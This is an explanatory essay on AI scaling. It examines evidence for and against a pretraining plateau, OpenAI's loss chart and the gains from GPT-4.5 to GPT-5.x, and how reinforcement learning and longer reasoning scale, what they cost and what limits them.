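Altman warned that GPT-4.5 was giant and expensive and would not top the benchmarks. According to Transformer, people widely saw it as a disappointment, and it strengthened doubts inside AI companies about scaling. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and would have seen this as "a big disaster". This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference.

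In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi read the values off OpenAI's chart and found two pairs of models with similar losses. GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. GPT-4.5, which had convinced many people that pretraining had stopped working, therefore predicted code better than several of its successors.

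This contradicts the strongest claim of a plateau, that a larger pretraining run no longer lowers the loss, but it doesn't show that the loss fell as much as predicted. The chart also helps explain GPT-4.5's reception, because by early 2025 users could compare it with reasoning models, which did much better on mathematics for less money and without a larger base model.

### GPT-5 was not a larger run

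Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was trained with less compute than its predecessor, but the public had no reason to expect this. When it came out in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users were unimpressed, some wanted the previous model back, and critics said that scaling had failed. Because GPT-5 used less training compute, its performance isn't evidence of what more compute would have done.

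Transformer attributes OpenAI's restraint partly to a shortage of chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Their replacements, the H100s, were about three times as good. A run of the same length with 100 times the compute would therefore have needed about 800,000 H100s, which is more than You thinks OpenAI had for all its work.

Training models to reason also offered similar gains at a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". OpenAI could have waited a year for a bigger GPT-5, but it was under intense pressure to release something better by that summer.

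xAI did try a very large run. The result, Grok 4, was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 is awkward for anyone who thinks compute settles everything. It is weaker evidence against the scaling law, which compares models trained in the same way, and xAI's training methods may have been less efficient than its rivals'.

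### Google's claim about Gemini 3

Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, made the opposite claim about Gemini 3 in November 2025. He wrote on X that the model had improved through better pretraining and post-training (the stages after pretraining). He said that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were "no walls in sight".

Published test scores rose sharply. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, up from 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But test scores reflect both kinds of training, and Google released neither the compute nor the loss, so outsiders cannot tell how much pretraining contributed. They have to rely on Vinyals, who was in a position to know, as they had to rely on employees' accounts of Orion.

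### The sudden fall of 2026

OpenAI's losses began to drop quickly after a long flat stretch. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the chart for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Even the slower line overstates progress in the middle years. It falls by about 0.07 over three years, which is less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

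OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to AI systems helping with the work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the chart as confirming his year-long argument that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention.

There are several reasons to be careful with the shape of the curve:

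- OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a 5% higher loss per token. A model that appears level with GPT-4 would then really be better by about 0.05.
- The sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out.
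- A developer can lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training mixture, at some cost to everything else.

The tokeniser problem would mainly affect the comparison between GPT-4 and later models. It couldn't explain a steep fall in 2026 among models that share a tokeniser.

Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokeniser, and reported a loss of 0.819. That is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two companies have now achieved a loss well below GPT-4's.

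### Could anyone detect a shortfall from outside?

OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training compute instead, and without it nobody can place the models on a scaling curve. OpenAI also didn't publish the losses it had predicted for the models.

Even knowing the compute would not be enough, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. Suppose that reducible loss on this text falls with compute as in the refitted Chinchilla law. The table shows how much more compute than GPT-4 a model would then need to reach a loss of 0.76, for three guesses at the floor:

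| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.65 | About 125 times |

All three guesses fit Pachocki's expectation that models will soon reach 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI used 50 times GPT-4's compute, the same result would fall seriously short of the prediction under the first guess and exceed it under the last.

Since GPT-4, some developers of open models have published forecasts alongside their results, as Cerebras did in 2023. DeepSeek reported in January 2024 that its 67-billion-parameter model had performed close to the level predicted by a curve fitted to runs with about a thousandth of its compute. Both companies' models used far less compute than GPT-4, so their results are weak evidence about frontier models.

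OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have published both a predicted and an actual loss for any flagship model after GPT-4. Developers are also disclosing less in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several of the most resource-intensive systems now come without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Outsiders therefore cannot determine whether later models fell short of the scaling law's predictions.

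### What the capabilities index adds

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that have no tests in common. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scores 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and have risen by about 16 a year since.

Abilities kept improving through the years when the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed. The loss then started falling seven times as fast, but the index rose only about one and a half times as fast. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks longer reasoning probably caused an earlier speed-up in the index.

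Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two sources of progress. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores on the index still rose about half as fast (interval 35% to 75%) as at the open frontier. By this estimate, an index that gained 15 points a year would gain about 8 even if pretraining stopped improving. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text, but he isn't sure that it applies to closed models.

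Whether progress has sped up again in 2026 depends partly on which models are counted. METR studied Anthropic's progress from the inside and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case for a speedup relies on unreleased models. The public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model of spring 2026. Epoch also finds steady progress at the frontier, at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

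### The sceptics' best evidence

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), and returned to the question in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her evidence. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times the parameters, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She also found a systematic trend of small models beating much larger ones across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

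The Chinchilla law predicts part of this. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, too few for a model of its size. Falcon is harder to explain, because its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B. If both models had used the same training recipe and quality of text, the refitted law predicts that Falcon's loss would have been 0.09 lower than Llama 3 8B's. Llama's better text or training must have more than made up for that difference. Hooker's comparison is good evidence that compute alone is a poor guide to which of two developers' models is better, but it doesn't show that either developer would have gained nothing from a larger run.

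In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the improvement of early 2026 to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than to larger models. He also notes that Mythos was not far above the trend on Epoch's index. OpenAI's chart gives him some support that he didn't have when he wrote this in May. It shows that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting code from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so most of the progress that users saw must have come from something other than better base models. The lack of improvement was partly OpenAI's choice, though, since it wasn't building ever larger models in those years.

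The most authoritative statement on this side is the 2026 report of AI100, a Stanford study in which a panel of experts assesses AI every five years. The 2026 panel had 12 members, including Hooker. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thinks scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now short of new, high-quality data, and that the compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

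OpenAI published its chart less than two weeks later. Loss can keep falling despite a shortage of data, since better training methods can get more from the same text, but the chart would have surprised anyone who took the report to mean that pretraining had stalled. Stanford HAI, the institute that also runs AI100, had written in its annual index that AI capability "is not plateauing". The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because AI100's is about the inputs to training and Stanford HAI's is about test scores. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), AI100 expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace continues.

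### Which forecasts failed

Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He says his essay was about the limits of pure scaling, but GPT-4 was largely a product of scaling, and its loss matched OpenAI's forecast. In another early essay, Marcus cited a manuscript estimating that scaling models to master BIG-bench, then a leading collection of tests, would take over a quarter of the electricity that the United States used in 2022. By mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was scoring above 90% on a selection of BIG-bench's hardest tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, and Anthropic had plainly used far less electricity than that. The plateau that Sutskever described did not last either, at least on OpenAI's measure.

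The defenders' promises about particular models have been no more accurate. Orion was a smaller advance than Altman had led his staff to expect. Enthusiasts had spent years extrapolating from a hundredfold increase in compute for each whole version number, a pattern that ended with GPT-5. The claim "There is no wall" was true of the loss, but no one could have inferred from it that OpenAI's next main release would use less pretraining compute than the one before it.

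No one on either side predicted which abilities a model would have at a given loss. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at the losses where they did. Zvi accepts that loss and ability are correlated but questions how much of the jump in mathematics was due to the lower loss, since so much else was improving at the same time.

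The next useful test of the scaling law may come soon. You (2025) estimated that nobody would pretrain a model with 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, until 2027. If the developer registers a predicted loss before such a run begins, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders would learn more about the law from the result than from the reception of every model since GPT-4.

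## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning avoid the data limit?

Much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, whose base models had similar losses, probably came from using compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. RL trains a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program can check. Longer reasoning lets the finished model write more before it answers. In both cases the model writes the text itself, so neither needs new human prose the way pretraining does.

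### Learning from checked attempts

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. Leaving out some refinements, their method works like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
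3. The training procedure subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

They had only about 53,000 problems and extended training by repeating them. Repetition seems to do less harm here than with prose, probably because the model writes new attempts on every pass. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, in which up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as training on fresh ones.

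Using more compute when answering needs no training data. A model can reason for longer, or answer many times and choose among the results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports its results on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. The model solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 answers.

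### What the curves measure

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and one against the compute used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed their numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis probably counts only compute for reasoning training, not pretraining.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more compute for answering, and from 33% to 66% with more RL. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points in the first case and 17 in the second, so returns diminished throughout both ranges.

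Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that also levels off:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, and compute in GPU-hours. B was about 2 for their best recipe, which gives:

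| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 80% |
| 4 times | 94% |
| 8 times | 98% |

The whole study took over 400,000 GPU-hours. In the longest run, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and used it to correctly predict the next 50,000. That is good evidence that the formula holds over one doubling of compute, but OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated much further.

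The ceiling on the pass rate depends on the model and the training method. The best recipe tested had a ceiling of 61%, give or take two points. In an earlier version, more precise arithmetic in the network's last step raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens on one set of problems doesn't show that RL would stop helping on harder ones.

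Several developers' RL training curves from 2026 have not flattened yet. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that scores on mathematics and coding tests rose in line with the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of RL steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same trend for success on the training tasks, and smooth gains on tasks not used in training.

A straight-line trend may be only the middle of a curve that levels off later. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to test scores from the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning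 tests than for mathematics.

One way around the ceiling is to rate models against each other. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two computer games without any human text. They compared the agents using Elo, the chess rating system. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of the time. The trend held for forecasts at up to 100 times the compute. However, in one game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the team doubts that every environment has a scaling law.

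### Who pays for longer answers?

Ord argues that RL has mostly helped by teaching models to make use of longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Claude that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted scores against answer length to estimate what the reasoning model would have scored with answers as short as the earlier model's, and treated any remaining lead as the gain from training itself.

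| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers were about 30 times as long and cost about 30 times as much. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Longer answers are also slower. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

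Ord also thinks that RL was a bargain only while it was a small part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025. (If so, its pretraining took only about half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations assumed earlier, and the projected dates for using up the text come about five months later at fivefold growth.)

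He then estimates what it would take for RL alone to match the jump between two GPT generations:

1. Earlier studies equate the usual hundredfold increase in pretraining compute with roughly 1,000 times the compute for answering.
2. On the o1 charts, RL needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does for the same gain.
3. RL would therefore have to grow about a million times.

This estimate multiplies several rough comparisons, and the second step depends on slopes read from charts without numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence thin and notes that better RL methods can change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe's slope was more than twice as steep as that of a widely used older one.

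Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but it doubts that the cost will stay high. The price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly.

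Training can also shorten the reasoning directly. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for thinking time. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by lengthening its answers.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain remains at equal output length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that about half does, based on the reasoning model's scores with its thinking turned off. Ord replied that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the earlier one. His estimates are lower but still show a gain of 4 to 9 points. They come from a single pair of early models, and he says comparing successive generations of reasoning models matters more.

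The price of existing abilities can fall while new ones remain expensive. A task that only the longest reasoning can solve today may be cheap in two years, but by then developers will be paying for long reasoning on harder tasks.

### The shortage of good problems

RL has a supply problem of its own. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, all its attempts get the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is

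1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is almost certain when p is 50%. The probability falls to 15% when p is 1% or 99%, and to under 2% when p is 0.1%. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. A model therefore uses up problems as it improves, even if it could safely repeat them. Developers then have to find harder problems with answers they can verify.

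Reinforcement learning also gives sparse feedback. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, while in Khatri's standard set-up an attempt of up to 14,000 tokens earned a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), models that score the intermediate steps can give more feedback than a check of the final answer, but running them takes more compute.

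Programs can seldom check answers to health questions, and Meta worked with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data for them. This suggests that human expertise remains a bottleneck even where the supply of text is not. RL on practical tasks also requires realistic environments. For software engineering, a model needs working copies of programs, tools to change them, and tests that detect whether a change succeeded. Epoch AI thinks much of the likely progress in RL since o1 comes from better and more varied tasks and environments.

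Tasks with slow results are a harder problem. Khatri's longest run made 7,400 updates. If each update had to wait a week for the outcome of a business decision or a laboratory experiment, the run would take 142 years. Developers can try many tasks at once, but each update still has to wait for results from a recent version of the model. They could use a quicker substitute, such as another model's judgement, but the training would only be as good as that judgement.

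### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

If RL only draws out what a model learned from text, the supply of text still limits what the model can do. Researchers test this by giving the original model, before RL, many attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which the original models often caught up with their RL-trained versions when both had enough attempts.

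Cheng and colleagues mostly found the same. After RL, models usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

Even that result doesn't prove that RL added an ability. If RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the original model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the two models' answers and found that the RL-trained model used fewer per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are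 too few to establish that the original model couldn't already use those strategies.

There is better evidence that RL can combine existing skills in new ways. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two functions separately and withheld examples of applying one to the result of the other. RL taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. But in Qu's own tests on three small models, even models that had mastered every separate skill could fail to improve if they never found a complete solution by chance. A few examples of combining the skills made success possible, and RL then produced large gains.

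Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the link between RL and pretraining data in chess, where they could control all the data a model was trained on. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced moves the model was already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves it had almost never made before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

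The pretraining loss predicted how well a model did after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. A shortage of pretraining data would therefore make a model weaker at the start of RL and slow its improvement during RL.

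Human data isn't always necessary, since the game-playing system AlphaZero learned from self-play alone, as did Zheng's agents. But a language model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct solution, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Microsoft AI's model learned to reason without any examples of reasoning, but its developers had first pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens from human-written sources.

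In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew for a model with 20 million parameters. This makes RL a plausible use for compute when a developer doesn't have enough new text for more pretraining. But those shares were best for success on the first try. When models had 16 tries, additional pretraining often helped more than the same compute used for RL.
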